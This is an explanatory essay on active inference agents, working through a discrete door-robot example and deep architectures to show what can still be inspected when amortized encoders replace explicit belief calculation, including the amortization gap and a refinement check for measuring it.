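# Opacity from amortized inference in deep active inference agents: what can still be inspected, and how

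## Active inference and the claim that its agents are transparent

Active inference is a mathematical framework that treats perception, learning and action as forms of probabilistic inference. It grew out of theoretical neuroscience, mainly the work of Karl Friston at University College London, and is based on his free energy principle, which proposes, roughly, that living things persist by keeping their sensory input unsurprising. Neuroscientists have used active inference to simulate reading, eye movements, navigation and hallucinations, and engineers have since used it to build artificial agents.

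An active inference agent has a generative model, which is a joint probability model of the hidden states of the world, the observations those states cause, and the agent's own actions. The agent perceives by working out which hidden states best explain its observations, and it acts by using the same model to predict where each action would lead. Several proponents call such agents transparent, in contrast to ordinary neural networks, because a designer can print out both the model and the resulting beliefs. The contrast is less clear for deep active inference agents, because they use trained neural networks to compute the probability distributions. One of these networks, the encoder, learns to output a belief in a single pass instead of computing it afresh for each observation. This shortcut is called amortized inference.

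### A door, a light and four tables

In a discrete agent, the designer lists and names every state, and the generative model is a set of probability tables. Suppose a robot stands in front of a door and can sense it only through a light sensor. The hidden state $s$ is "open" or "closed", the observation $o$ is "light" or "dark", and the robot can push or wait. This is usually modelled as a partially observable Markov decision process, a decision problem in which the state changes step by step under the agent's actions and the agent sees only indirect evidence of it. *Active inference on discrete state-spaces* (Da Costa, Parr and colleagues, 2020) derives the whole theory for agents of this kind. By convention, each probability table has a letter.

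| Table | Each entry is | Values for the door |
|---|---|---|
| A, likelihood | $p(o_t=i \mid s_t=j)$ | light has probability 0.8 if open, 0.2 if closed |
| B, transition (one per action $u$) | $p(s_{t+1}=i \mid s_t=j, u)$ | a push opens a closed door with probability 0.9 and leaves an open one open; waiting changes nothing |
| C, preference | $p^*(o=i)$ | light 0.9, dark 0.1 |
| D, prior | $p(s_1=i)$ | open 0.3, closed 0.7 |

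Active inference deliberately expresses preferences as probabilities. In the preference table, the designer assigns high probabilities to the wanted observations, and the agent then avoids surprise by bringing them about. "Belief" is a technical term here, meaning a probability distribution over some variable.

Now the sensor registers light. Bayes' rule multiplies the prior probability of each state by the probability of light in that state. For "open" the product is 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.24, and for "closed" it is 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.14. The two sum to 0.38, which is the total probability of seeing light under this model. Dividing gives the posterior, the agent's belief after the observation:

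$$p(\text{open} \mid \text{light}) = \frac{0.24}{0.38} \approx 0.63$$

The belief in "open" has risen from 0.3 to 0.63. The 0.3 from table D, the 0.8 and 0.2 from table A, and the sensor reading, which selected the "light" row, fully explain the change.

With two states the division is trivial. With many interacting variables the sum in the denominator runs over every combination of their values and soon becomes too large to compute, so active inference agents search for a good approximate posterior $q(s)$ instead. They score candidates by variational free energy, which Goldwyn, Johnson and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Post Hoc User Study*, write in this form:

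$$F[q] = \underbrace{-\mathbb{E}_{q}[\ln p(o \mid s)]}_{\text{inaccuracy}} + \underbrace{D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q(s) \,\|\, p(s))}_{\text{complexity}} \;\geq\; -\ln p(o)$$

Inaccuracy is high when the candidate belief explains the observation badly, and complexity is high when the candidate is far from the prior, as measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$, which is never negative. The right-hand side is the surprise of the observation, a measure of how improbable it is under the model, so free energy bounds this surprise.

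The door example shows the trade-off between complexity and inaccuracy. A robot that ignores the light and keeps its belief at 0.3 has zero complexity but an inaccuracy of 1.194. A robot that moves its belief to 0.9 reduces inaccuracy to 0.362 but has a complexity of 0.794, for a total free energy of 1.156. At 0.63, inaccuracy is 0.734 and complexity is 0.234. Their sum, 0.968, equals $-\ln 0.38$, the lowest possible value. The free energy of any other belief exceeds this minimum by that belief's divergence from the exact posterior. Free energy therefore also measures the error in a belief, provided someone can compute the minimum to compare against.

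### Choosing an action

Variational free energy needs an observation, and the future has not supplied one yet. For planning, the agent uses expected free energy (EFE), a score for each policy $\pi$, which in this literature means a sequence of actions. For one step ahead it reads:

$$G(\pi) = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{q(o \mid \pi)}[-\ln p^*(o)]}_{\text{preference cost}} - \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{q(o,s \mid \pi)}[\ln q(s \mid o,\pi) - \ln q(s \mid \pi)]}_{\text{expected information gain}}$$

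For longer policies, the agent adds up the scores for each step. The first part of the score penalises policies that lead to unwanted observations. The second rewards policies whose observations would reduce uncertainty about the hidden state, which gives active inference agents their built-in curiosity. A lower score is better, and the agent makes each policy's probability proportional to $\exp(-G(\pi))$. Starting from the belief of 0.63, the robot evaluates its two options as follows.

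| Action | Predicted "open" | Predicted "light" | Preference cost | Information gain | EFE | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | 0.63 | 0.58 | 1.03 | 0.18 | 0.85 | 0.43 |
| Push | 0.96 | 0.78 | 0.59 | 0.03 | 0.56 | 0.57 |

Waiting yields more information than pushing, because the robot is still unsure whether the door is open and a second sensor reading would reduce that uncertainty. After a push, the door is almost certainly open, so another reading would add little. The robot still favours pushing because of its preferences. If the designer sets both entries in the preference table to 0.5, the preference term becomes 0.69 for both actions. The actions then differ only in information gain, and the robot favours waiting with probability 0.54. The edit to the preference table explains the whole change in behaviour.

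Other papers instead split EFE into risk (the divergence between predicted and preferred states) and ambiguity (how uncertain observations remain once the state is known). The two forms differ by a divergence term that Da Costa and colleagues assume to be small. Before attributing a choice to "curiosity", an inspector should check which version the code computes.

### What the proponents claim

Albarracin, Hipólito and colleagues (2023) make the boldest version of the transparency claim in *Designing explainable artificial intelligence with active inference*. They describe deep learning systems as black boxes that outsiders can hardly audit, and write that, "at one level", committing to a generative model "dissolves the explainability problem", because it gives direct access to the agent's beliefs and to the way it updates them. They later add that the model's factors are explicitly labelled,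 so a reader can see their contributions directly from its structure. This is a separate reason, since an agent could give full access to its beliefs without having labels on them.

The claim also has limits that summaries tend to omit. The intended audience is a user or stakeholder already fluent in such models. For explanations in everyday language, the paper suggests attaching a large language model, which it classes as a black box, so a lay user would read text produced by the least inspectable part of the system. The paper proposes an architecture but reports no experiment with it. All seven authors list an affiliation with VERSES, a Los Angeles company that develops active inference technology and paid for the paper's open access publication.

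(The vocabulary can trip up a newcomer here. When Albarracin and colleagues discuss introspection they borrow a philosophical usage in which a "transparent" process is one that an agent looks through, like a clean window, and cannot itself examine. "Opaque" processes are the ones it can examine. In debates about inspecting AI systems the words run the other way, and that is the sense they have here.)

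Friston, Ramstead and colleagues (2024) make a related case in *Designing Ecosystems of Intelligence from First Principles*, a white paper whose authors also all list VERSES as an affiliation. They want AI systems to have "explicit beliefs" about the state of the world, and they object that users cannot tell how confident non-probabilistic systems are. That is a fair point in favour of probabilistic models, but it concerns uncertainty, and a system can report well-calibrated confidence about a variable that nobody can identify. The paper nearly concedes this when it rates low-dimensional, disentangled representations, in which each variable tracks one separate cause, as easier for people to interpret than generic latent ones.

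Researchers outside VERSES also make the claim. Da Costa, Zhao and colleagues list affiliations with Imperial College London, Common Sense Machines, MIT and University College London. Their paper *Active Inference as a Model of Agency* (2024) states that "all differences in behaviour are explicit in differences in world model". The door robot is a small example of this, since editing its preference table was enough to make it wait instead of push.

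However, the transparency claim is weaker than it sounds when applied to inspecting machines. The same paper argues that any reinforcement learning agent (one trained to maximise reward) that meets its assumptions behaves identically to an active inference agent under some *implicit* prediction and preference models. If so, opaque agents also have an active inference description, and the existence of that description cannot by itself make an agent readable. Readability depends on whether an inspector can find the models in the agent, which the paper does not address because it explicitly leaves the agent's representations out of scope.

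Wilson, Albarracin and colleagues (2026) make the most recent and most explicit version of the claim in *Active Inference*, a paper on measuring degrees of agency in AI systems. They write that active inference agents have mechanistic transparency, because every internal variable has a defined probabilistic role, and semantic transparency, because an observer can interpret beliefs and preferences as belief-like and desire-like. They describe a chain that an observer can retrace from belief updating through the preference-weighted calculation of EFE to the selected policy and then the action. No author lists VERSES as an affiliation on this paper, though Albarracin and Friston also co-wrote the 2023 one. Their experiment tracks how much control an agent has over its future observations. It does not test whether the chain helps people who did not build the agent explain it better.

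### Four questions inside one claim

The word "transparent" covers four questions about any variable in such an agent: what role it has in the calculation, what it represents in the world, whether its value is the belief that the model implies, and whether it drives the action. These questions are separate, and even discrete agents can be transparent in one of these respects but not in another. They look like a single question in the door robot because the designer settled all of them while filling in the tables.

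A number's role is easy to establish. The number 0.63 is the posterior probability of the first hidden state because of where it appears in the equations, so no experiment is needed to confirm this and no bad behaviour by the robot would refute it. This is what Wilson and colleagues mean by mechanistic transparency, and they are right about discrete agents. It is narrower than "mechanistic interpretability", which means working out which internal features and connections of a trained network produce its behaviour and testing the answer by intervention.

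Readers can infer more from the names of the roles than the equations support. *Is the 'Agent' Paradigm a Limiting Framework for Next-Generation Intelligent Systems?* (2025) criticises the field's habit of describing its models in human terms such as "beliefs", "curiosity" and "goals". This criticism applies to the semantic half of the transparency claim, because calling a variable belief-like restates its role in more human terms without specifying what the belief is about.

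What a variable stands for depends on how it connects to the world. Da Costa and colleagues warn in their 2020 synthesis that an agent's hidden states "may or may not exist in the external world". The issue soon arises even for an agent that Wilson and colleagues built entirely by hand. The agent is in a small T-shaped maze with cheese on one side and an electric shock on the other, and it can go left, go right, or visit a cue that reveals where the cheese is. Its model has three hidden states, called State 1, State 2 and State 3. Partway through the example, Wilson and colleagues ask, "What is the meaning of these hidden states?"

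People interpreted the three states by tracing their connections. Going left or right leads to State 1, which yields cheese or shock with equal probability, so State 1 means being stuck with a random outcome. The cue leads to State 2 or State 3, each of which produces a distinct signal. This interpretation is convincing, and it takes only a page because there are three states and a handful of table entries. But the people doing it already knew the role of every variable.

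Labels can also become inaccurate as the agent learns. In the scheme that Da Costa and colleagues set out, an agent learns its likelihood table by counting. After each trial, it adds to the count for every pairing of a state with the observation it made, in proportion to its belief in that state. Suppose the robot's 0.8 comes from seeing light 8 times in 10 with the door open, and its 0.2 from seeing light 2 times in 10 with the door closed. If it sees light once more and its belief that the door is open is 0.63, the first count rises to 8.63 out of 10.63 and the second to 2.37 out of 10.37. The entries become 0.81 and 0.23. Every step can be traced, which is an advantage over a trained network, but the robot never checked whether the door was open. If the light comes from a lamp newly installed in the corridor, these updates gradually turn "open" into a state that tracks the lamp, while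 the designer's file keeps the old label.

Checking whether a value is the belief that the model implies requires calculation. The robot could calculate its belief about the door exactly. Larger discrete agents usually approximate their beliefs because they have to assume a simplified form for the posterior, for instance by treating dependent variables as independent. Da Costa and colleagues note that each such simplification trades off the quality of the inference against the amount of computation. If the robot reported 0.9 after seeing the light, the number would be wrong even though it was stored under the right variable, and someone reading the log would have to redo the calculation to notice.

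An agent's belief can also follow correctly from its model and still be wrong about the world. Goldwyn and colleagues built discrete agents that estimate the average height of two bars in a chart, to reproduce the errors people make when they read graphs. In some runs, the simulated environment shifts what the agent sees towards the nearest tick mark on the axis, so a true height $v$ with nearest tick $\tau(v)$ appears as $(1-\lambda)v + \lambda\tau(v)$. With $\lambda$ at 0.5, a bar at 1.4 whose nearest tick is 1 looks like a bar at 1.2. The agent's likelihood table doesn't include this shift, so the agent updates correctly on distorted evidence and reports the result with no sign of error. A reader can inspect the agent's beliefs at every step and see what it has concluded, but can't tell from those beliefs alone that it is mistaken.

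Wilson and colleagues describe a chain from belief to EFE to choice. In the door robot, an inspector can confirm that the belief is part of the cause of the action by changing it. If the inspector raises the robot's belief that the door is open from 0.63 to 0.99 and reruns the calculation, the probability of a push falls from 0.57 to 0.50, because a push can hardly help if the door is already open.

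Many discrete agents, however, have a fifth table, E, which *Mapping Husserlian phenomenology onto active inference* (2022) describes as holding baseline preferences over policies. E acts as a habit, making a policy's probability proportional to $E(\pi)\exp(-G(\pi))$. If the robot has a habit of waiting, with E at 0.8 for waiting and 0.2 for pushing, the probability of a push drops to 0.25, even though the belief is still 0.63 and EFE still favours the push. An explanation based only on the robot's beliefs and preferred outcomes would describe both correctly but give the wrong reason for its waiting. In a discrete agent, reading table E as well corrects the explanation.

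All of these checks are easy to do on the door robot because its tables are small and a person wrote them. In a deep active inference agent, each variable still has the role the equations give it, but training sets the numbers inside the networks, and nobody names the latent states they compute. Some active inference researchers exempt neural versions from the transparency claim for this reason.

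## The networks of a deep agent and what each one replaces

Table A of the door robot has two rows because the light sensor can report only "light" or "dark". If the robot had a camera instead, table A would need a row for every possible image, and nobody could write it. Even a small colour image of 32 by 32 pixels is a list of 3,072 numbers. If each number can take 256 values, there are about $10^{7398}$ possible images.

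Learning is a problem as well as storage. Discrete agents learn by counting, and an agent with a camera would hardly ever see exactly the same image twice. Counting one image also doesn't change the entry for an image that differs by a single pixel. A neural network uses the same weights for every input, so training on one image also changes its output for similar images.

Planning has a similar problem. Millidge (2019), in *Deep Active Inference as Variational Policy Gradients*, calls the older agents "tabular" and notes that they project every possible sequence of actions forward to the planning horizon. With four actions and ten steps, there are 1,048,576 sequences.

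The bigger change for an inspector is that most deep active inference agents learn their states during training, because nobody has a list of states for a camera in a cluttered room. When a designer filled in tables by hand, they first decided what the states were, such as the door being "open" or "closed".

### One perception step

In *Deep active inference agents using Monte-Carlo methods*, Fountas, Mediano and colleagues (2020) built an agent from four networks: an encoder, a decoder, a transition network and a policy network, which they call the habitual network. Champion, Grześ and colleagues (2023) reviewed the published designs in *Deconstructing deep active inference* and rated this agent the most ambitious and complete.

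Fountas and colleagues tested the agent on two tasks. One uses dSprites, a dataset of simple shapes with known position, size, rotation and type. The agent moves a shape up, down, left or right and receives a reward when the shape crosses the bottom edge of the image. The reward depends on the shape's type and where it crosses. The other task uses Animal-AI, a simulated 3D arena where the agent moves towards green objects and avoids red ones. In both tasks the latent state is a vector of ten real numbers.

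During training, the agent processes each new image as follows.

1. The encoder takes the image and outputs ten means and ten variances. These define a Gaussian distribution over the latent state, which is the agent's posterior.
2. The agent draws one latent vector from this distribution. In each dimension it computes $s = \mu + \sigma\epsilon$, where $\mu$ is the mean, $\sigma$ is the standard deviation and $\epsilon$ is a random draw from a standard Gaussian.
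3. The decoder takes the latent vector and outputs a value between 0 and 1 for every pixel, which it treats as the probability that the pixel is on. Displayed together, these values form a reconstructed image.
4. The transition network takes the previous latent vector and the last action, and outputs its own ten means and ten variances. This is a prediction of the current latent state made without the new image.

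The decoder replaces table A, and the transition network replaces table B. The encoder replaces the calculation that turned the robot's prior and the sensor reading into 0.63, so it has no corresponding table.

One loss function trains all four networks:

$$F_t = \underbrace{-\mathbb{E}_{q(s_t)}[\ln p(o_t \mid s_t)]}_{\text{reconstruction}} + \underbrace{D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q(s_t)\,\|\,p(s_t \mid s_{t-1},a_{t-1}))}_{\text{KL}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{q(s_t)}[D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q(a_t)\,\|\,p(a_t))]}_{\text{habit}}$$

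The reconstruction and KL terms are the inaccuracy and complexity that made up the door robot's free energy. The habit term is new and measures how far the policy network's action probabilities are from the planner's.

The reconstruction term sums a penalty over all pixels. If a pixel is on and the decoder gave it a probability of 0.9, the penalty is $-\ln 0.9$, or 0.105. At a probability of 0.5, the penalty is 0.693. An object that covers only a few pixels therefore adds little to the loss even if the decoder leaves it out completely, however much it matters for the task.

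The KL term compares the encoder's output with the transition network's prediction. Suppose in one dimension the encoder outputs a mean of 0.8 with a standard deviation of 0.1, and the transition network predicted 0.5 with a standard deviation of 0.2. The divergence is 1.44. If the predicted mean had been 0.8, the divergence would have been 0.32.

Fountas and colleagues train the transition network on the KL term alone, but they train the encoder and decoder on the reconstruction and KL terms together. Training therefore also moves the encoder towards states that the transition network can predict easily. The latent vector is a compromise between reconstructing the image well and predicting the next vector well, and neither goal requires a dimension to match anything a person would name.

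The door robot lowered its free energy by adjusting one belief about one observation. Training instead adjusts the encoder's weights to lower the average free energy over many images. For dSprites this took 700,000 optimisation steps and about 26 hours on one graphics card. In amortized inference, the designer trains the encoder once, in advance, so that inferring each later belief takes little computation.

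Amortized inference also changes what goes into a belief. The door robot used its prior of 0.3 to calculate its new belief. The encoder of Fountas and colleagues takes only the current image, so the agent's previous belief doesn't directly affect the new one. The previous belief affects the encoder only during training, through the KL term, so an inspector who finds a strange belief in this agent can't trace it to a strange prior.

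Two details of the transition network could also mislead someone reading its output. In dSprites, the network learns to predict the state five simulation steps ahead, not the state at the next frame. The agent also divides the predicted variance by a precision factor that depends on how closely the policy network matches the planner. With the published settings for dSprites, this factor ranges from about 1.5 to 2.5. The same raw output can therefore give a variance about 40% smaller late in training, when the policy network has learned to match the planner, even if the world is no more predictable.

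The agent chooses actions by running a tree search through imagined futures, and the policy network learns to reproduce the search's choices. Fountas and colleagues still set the preferences by hand, as the door robot's designer did when filling in table C. They encode the task's reward as the log-probability of future observations.

### Other combinations of the same parts

Millidge's design also has networks for perception and transition, but the experiments leave out the encoder and decoder because the simulated tasks give the agent the full state. In CartPole, where the agent balances a pole by pushing a cart, the state is the position and velocity of the cart and the angle and angular velocity of the pole. Millidge's main addition is a critic, a network that outputs the EFE of an action directly, so the agent doesn't have to simulate the future.

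Çatal, Verbelen and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Perception and Planning with Deep Active Inference*, did roughly the reverse, learning the states and keeping the planning explicit. Their agent drives a car up a hill and receives only a noisy position reading, so it has to infer velocity. It does this in a four-dimensional latent state with no dimension reserved for velocity. The agent has no policy network and plans by simulating futures up to 90 steps ahead. To set its preferences, Çatal and colleagues drove the car to the top by hand and recorded the final latent state. The preference is a Gaussian centred on that vector, so interpreting the agent's goal requires first working out what the four dimensions represent.

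van der Himst and Lanillos (2020), in *Deep Active Inference for Partially Observable MDPs*, went back to CartPole but gave the agent only images. Their encoder turns the last four frames into 32 means and 32 variances, although the true state has just four values. A policy network and a critic both take these 64 numbers as input. The transition network outputs a single predicted vector with no variance, because van der Himst and Lanillos replaced the KL term with a mean squared error. An inspector can see what this network predicts but not how uncertain the prediction is.

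### The recurrent state-space model

A single image often leaves out things the agent needs to know, such as what is behind it or how fast something is moving. Many recent agents therefore use a recurrent state-space model (RSSM), which *Learning Latent Dynamics for Planning from Pixels* (Hafner, Lillicrap and colleagues, 2018) introduced for a reward-maximising agent. Dreamer, a family of reinforcement learning agents that train on imagined futures, is built around the same model (Oh, 2026, *A Tutorial on World Models and Physical AI*).

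An RSSM splits the latent state into a deterministic part $h_t$ and a stochastic part $s_t$:

$$h_t = f(h_{t-1}, s_{t-1}, a_{t-1}), \qquad \hat{s}_t \sim p(s_t \mid h_t), \qquad s_t \sim q(s_t \mid h_t, o_t)$$

The function $f$ is a recurrent neural network that updates a running memory of past states and actions. The model uses this memory to predict $\hat{s}_t$ without the current observation, and this prediction is called an imagined state. When the observation arrives, the encoder combines it with the memory to produce $s_t$, which is called a filtered state. Planning has to use imagined states because the agent hasn't observed the future.

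Hafner and colleagues found that planning needed both a deterministic and a stochastic part in the model. A purely deterministic model can't represent several possible futures, and the planner easily exploits its mistakes. A purely stochastic model has trouble carrying information reliably over many steps, because all of it passes through random draws.

Unlike the encoder that Fountas and colleagues built, the encoder in an RSSM takes the past into account at run time, but it receives the past as a memory vector rather than a labelled prior. *The Posterior-Prior Epistemic Gap* (Kwon, Delavari and colleagues, 2026) uses an RSSM in an active inference agent for simulated driving. The deterministic part of the latent state has 256 numbers and the stochastic part has 64, and the Gaussian distribution covers only the 64. An inspector who prints only this Gaussian, the agent's "belief" in the technical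 sense, misses four-fifths of the latent state that the agent uses for decoding and planning.

### A robot with slow and fast states

*Real-World Robot Control by Deep Active Inference* (Fujii and Murata, 2025) extended this kind of model to a physical robot arm. A camera faces the arm and a small workspace with a dish, a pot, a pan and a lid, plus a red ball, a blue ball or both. The robot has to move a ball or the lid to match a goal image. It learns from recordings of people remotely operating the arm in eight patterns of movement.

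The world model has a slow layer and a fast layer, each with a deterministic and a stochastic part. Camera images enter the fast layer, which feeds the slow layer. A time constant makes the slow layer change more gradually. Fujii and Murata expected the slow states to represent the overall progress of the task, such as where the balls and the lid are, and the fast states to represent passing details. Their experiments measure prediction and task success, so they don't establish whether the states divide the information this way.

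The stochastic parts are categorical. The slow layer has four variables with four possible values each, which can form 256 combinations. The fast layer has eight variables with eight possible values each, which can form over 16 million. These states are discrete, like the door robot's, but they aren't readable, because nobody defined what each value means and the possible combinations no longer fit in a short list.

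To make planning fast, another network compresses 50-step movements into 64 "abstract actions". A separate abstract world model uses the current state and one of these actions to predict the slow state 50 steps later, without simulating the steps in between. The robot computes an EFE score for each abstract action and carries out the one with the lowest. Evaluating all 64 takes 2.37 milliseconds, compared with 71.8 milliseconds for rolling the world model forward step by step.

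Across 164 trials with balls and lids, the robot succeeded 70.7% of the time. A diffusion policy, which generates movements directly from recent images and the goal image, succeeded 24.4% of the time. When Fujii and Murata removed the hierarchy, success fell to 51.2%, so the slow and fast layers seem to help with the task, whatever their variables represent.

An inspector can see an EFE score and a predicted image of the outcome for each of this robot's abstract actions. In one case, the predicted image contained red balls on both the dish and the pan, although the scene had only a blue ball. The action was to move a ball out of the pot, and none of the demonstrations showed that movement with an empty pot. Fujii and Murata attribute most of the robot's failures to inconsistent predictions like this, which led it to choose unsuitable actions. A person can easily spot the error, but can't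 tell from the image alone whether it came from the abstract world model, the slow state or the decoder.

The robot also has one setting that is easy to read, a hand-tuned precision parameter that sets the weight of the goal relative to information gain. Fujii and Murata hid the contents of the pot under the lid and compared two actions. The robot moved the blue ball towards its goal when the parameter was 100 and opened the lid when it was 0.0001.

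### What an inspector can print out

The table below compares the door robot and other discrete agents with deep ones. Where deep designs differ, it lists the main alternatives.

| Quantity | Discrete agent | Deep agent | Available at run time | Still unknown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Belief | A probability for each named state | Output of the encoder | Means and variances, or category probabilities; in an RSSM, also the memory vector | What each number stands for; how close the output is to the best posterior |
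| Likelihood | Table A | Decoder | A reconstructed image for any latent vector | Which parts of the vector produce which parts of the image |
| Dynamics | Table B | Transition network | A predicted latent vector, usually with a variance | Which facts about the world survive the prediction |
| Preferences | Table C | A reward, a goal image, or a distribution over latent states | The chosen reward or image, or the parameters of the distribution | For latent preferences, which situations the agent prefers |
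| EFE | A sum over table entries | An estimate from simulated futures, or the output of a critic | A score for each evaluated action; separate terms if the agent simulates | Whether the estimate is accurate; with a critic, the reasons for the score |
| Action probabilities | EFE, plus table E if there is one | Counts from a tree search, a choice by lowest EFE, or a policy network | A probability for each action, or the chosen action | Which information in the latent state determined the choice |

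Every network in the table has an output that can be printed, and the equations still define its role. This makes a deep active inference agent easier to inspect than a network that maps images straight to actions, because the inspector at least knows where the beliefs, predictions and scores are. The decoder is especially useful because it turns a latent vector back into something a person can see. But a reconstruction is the output of a trained network, so it can omit information that the latent vector contains or add details that the vector doesn't determine.

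Preferences vary the most between designs. The robot arm's preference is a goal image, which anyone can look at. Kwon and colleagues instead fit a mixture of five Gaussians to the 64-dimensional latent states of expert driving. This makes sense because the planner works entirely in latent space and doesn't need to decode anything. But it makes preferences, the easiest thing to read in a discrete agent, as hard to read as beliefs.

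### Missing names and missing steps

Deep agents differ from the door robot in two ways. Their states have no names, and a network produces their answers in a single pass. Only the second difference is due to amortization, and either can occur without the other, as the table below shows. The alternative to amortized inference is iterative inference, where the agent works out each answer afresh, usually by generating candidates or improving a first guess.

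The simulated driver in *Emotion in an active inference model of human driving* (2026), for example, has named states and uses iterative inference. It updates its beliefs by Bayesian inference at every step, then generates and scores candidate actions. It predicts the motion of other vehicles with the bicycle model, a standard set of equations for how a vehicle moves at a given speed and steering angle.

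| | Named states | Unnamed states |
|---|---|---|
| Iterative | The simulated driver in *Emotion in an active inference model of human driving* | The planner of Kwon and colleagues, which improves its action sequences over five rounds |
| Amortized | The policy network of Millidge on CartPole, which takes position, velocity and angles | The encoder of Fountas and colleagues, which outputs a Gaussian over ten latent dimensions |

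Two of these examples concern inference about actions rather than states. Millidge's policy network amortizes the choice of action, while the simulator supplies the state. The agent of Kwon and colleagues has an amortized encoder but an iterative planner, which samples 500 action sequences, keeps the best 50, and uses them to generate the next round. An inspector can log every candidate and its score to see exactly how the planner arrived at its choice, but only in terms of latent vectors that nobody has labelled.

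Van der Himst and Lanillos tested two versions of their agent on CartPole. The policy network receives the four physical quantities in one version and the encoder's 64 numbers in the other. Both versions amortize the choice of action and use a critic to supply the EFE, so the comparison is fairly clean evidence that the state variables lose their names because the agent learns its states from images.

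A model can also keep its named states but lose the steps that compute its beliefs about them. Suppose someone trains a small network to output the door robot's posterior directly from the light sensor. When the sensor registers light, the network outputs 0.63, and the label "open" is still correct. But the 0.3 from table D and the 0.8 and 0.2 from table A no longer appear in the calculation. If the designer changes the prior to 0.5, the exact posterior becomes 0.80, but the network still outputs 0.63 until someone retrains it. An inspector can therefore no longer change a table entry and watch its effect on the belief, as was possible with the original robot.

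An inspector can still record every activation inside such a network, but the intermediate values have no assigned meaning, even if the final output does. In *Message passing-based inference in an autoregressive active inference agent* (2025), by contrast, the agent passes messages along a graph of its model's variables, and individual messages have a known mathematical meaning. For example, one is the exponentiated EFE before normalisation.

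Amortization also adds an approximation error, called the amortization gap. The encoder uses the same weights for every image, so the Gaussian it outputs for a particular image may be worse than the best Gaussian for that image. This error is in addition to any error from assuming a Gaussian.

Deep agents can also keep optimising their beliefs at run time, using forward and backward passes through a network, as Van der Himst and Lanillos mention. A designer could do the same with the ten latent dimensions in Fountas and colleagues' model by starting from the encoder's output, adjusting the means and variances to reduce free energy for the current image, and recording each adjustment. This would improve the belief and make its history traceable, but an inspector would still have to find out what the ten dimensions stand for.

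## Checking whether the encoder reports the belief the model implies

A deep agent's encoder outputs means and variances for every observation, including those it handles badly. To check whether these match the belief the generative model implies, an inspector has to compare them with a more accurate calculation, much as someone checking the door robot's log would redo the division.

Training doesn't guarantee that the encoder's belief matches the one the model implies, because the encoder uses the same weights for every observation. According to *Deep Active Inference* (2017), such a static mapping from inputs to beliefs somewhat limits how sensitive inference is to context.

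### The approximation gap and the amortization gap

As with the door robot, the free energy of a belief $q$ is the surprise of the observation plus the belief's divergence from the exact posterior:

$$F[q] = -\ln p(o) + D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q(s)\,\|\,p(s \mid o))$$

Let $q_\phi$ be the encoder's output. Let $q^*$ be the distribution with the lowest free energy for this observation among all those the encoder could in principle output, for example all Gaussians with independent dimensions. Adding and subtracting $F[q^*]$ splits the total error in two:

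$$F[q_\phi] + \ln p(o) = \underbrace{F[q^*] + \ln p(o)}_{\text{approximation gap}} + \underbrace{F[q_\phi] - F[q^*]}_{\text{amortization gap}}$$

The approximation gap is the error that remains even with the best distribution in the family, because the family may not contain the exact posterior. The rest of the error is the amortization gap. Neither gap can be negative. *Inference Suboptimality in Variational Autoencoders* (Cremer, Li and Duvenaud, 2018) introduced this split for variational autoencoders, which have an encoder and a decoder, as deep agents do, but no actions.

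A small example has an amortization gap and no approximation gap. Suppose a hidden state $s$ has the prior $\mathcal{N}(0,1)$, and a sensor measures it with noise of variance 1, so that the reading $o$ given $s$ is $\mathcal{N}(s,1)$. The prior and the sensor are equally precise, so the exact posterior is $\mathcal{N}(o/2, 1/2)$, with its mean halfway between 0 and the reading. Now suppose the encoder returns this posterior for readings between −4 and 4 but saturates outside that range, so its mean always stays between −2 and 2. At a reading of 6, the exact mean is 3, but the encoder's mean is at most 2.

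| Belief at a reading of 6 | Mean | Variance | Inaccuracy | Complexity | Free energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encoder's output | 2 | 0.5 | 9.17 | 2.10 | 11.27 |
| Exact posterior | 3 | 0.5 | 5.67 | 4.60 | 10.27 |

The exact posterior is Gaussian, so the approximation gap is zero. The amortization gap is 1 nat, the unit of information for natural logarithms. For two Gaussians with equal variance, the gap is the squared distance between the means divided by twice the variance, which also gives $1^2/(2 \times 0.5) = 1$.

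The reported variance of 0.5 does not reveal the error. In this model, the posterior variance is 0.5 for every reading, so the encoder reports it correctly. It measures how uncertain the agent should be after correct inference, not the size of the encoder's error. An inspector who treats a small variance as evidence of a reliable belief would be misled here.

Training would hardly correct the fault either, because under the model only about 0.5% of readings fall outside the range from −4 to 4. The amortization gap averaged over all readings is therefore only about 0.0004 nats.

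*The Diffusion Encoder* (2026) gives an example of the opposite kind. For large observations $x$ in its model, the posterior has two equal peaks, at $\sqrt{x}$ and $-\sqrt{x}$, so the observation reveals the size of the latent variable but not its sign. No Gaussian has this shape. If the peaks are narrow, far apart and roughly Gaussian, the best single Gaussian covers just one of them, which leaves an approximation gap of $\ln 2$, or 0.69 nats. The encoder's output then gives one sign nearly all the probability, and a better encoder that still outputs a single Gaussian can't fix this.

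### The refinement check

A designer could optimise the belief for a given observation at run time to improve it, and an inspector can use the same optimisation to estimate the amortization gap for that observation.

1. Freeze the generative model, meaning the decoder and the transition network, and save the observation along with the previous latent state and action.
2. Record the encoder's mean and variance, their free energy, and the action the agent chooses from them.
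3. Starting from the encoder's output, adjust the mean and variance by gradient steps until the free energy for this observation stops falling.
4. Let the agent choose again from the refined belief, using the same random draws, and compare free energy, mean and action with the first record.

In the example, the slope of the free energy at mean $m$ is $2m - 6$. The first step, with a step size of 0.1, moves the mean from 2 to 2.2, and each further step removes a fifth of the remaining error. The mean is 2.89 after ten steps and 2.99 after twenty.

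All three comparisons are necessary. The fall in free energy estimates the size of the gap and the change in the mean gives its direction, but neither shows whether the error changes the action. Suppose the agent brakes when it believes that $s$ is more likely than not to exceed 2.5. The probability of this is 0.24 under the encoder's output and 0.76 under the refined belief, so the agent should have braked and didn't. If the threshold were 1 instead, the probabilities would be 0.92 and 0.998, and the agent would brake under either belief, even though the gap would still be 1 nat.

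*Applications of the Free Energy Principle to Machine Learning and Neuroscience* (2021) points out that a few gradient steps from the encoder's output can improve a belief with little computation. Measuring the gap takes much more, because the steps must continue until the free energy settles. Cremer and colleagues averaged over 100 random samples at every step and stopped only after ten consecutive checks, 100 steps apart, showed no improvement. That requires at least 100,000 decoder passes for one image, compared with one encoder pass. They therefore tested 1,000 images from each of their two easier datasets and 100 from the hardest. This is practical for selected moments in a log, but hardly for every frame of a running robot.

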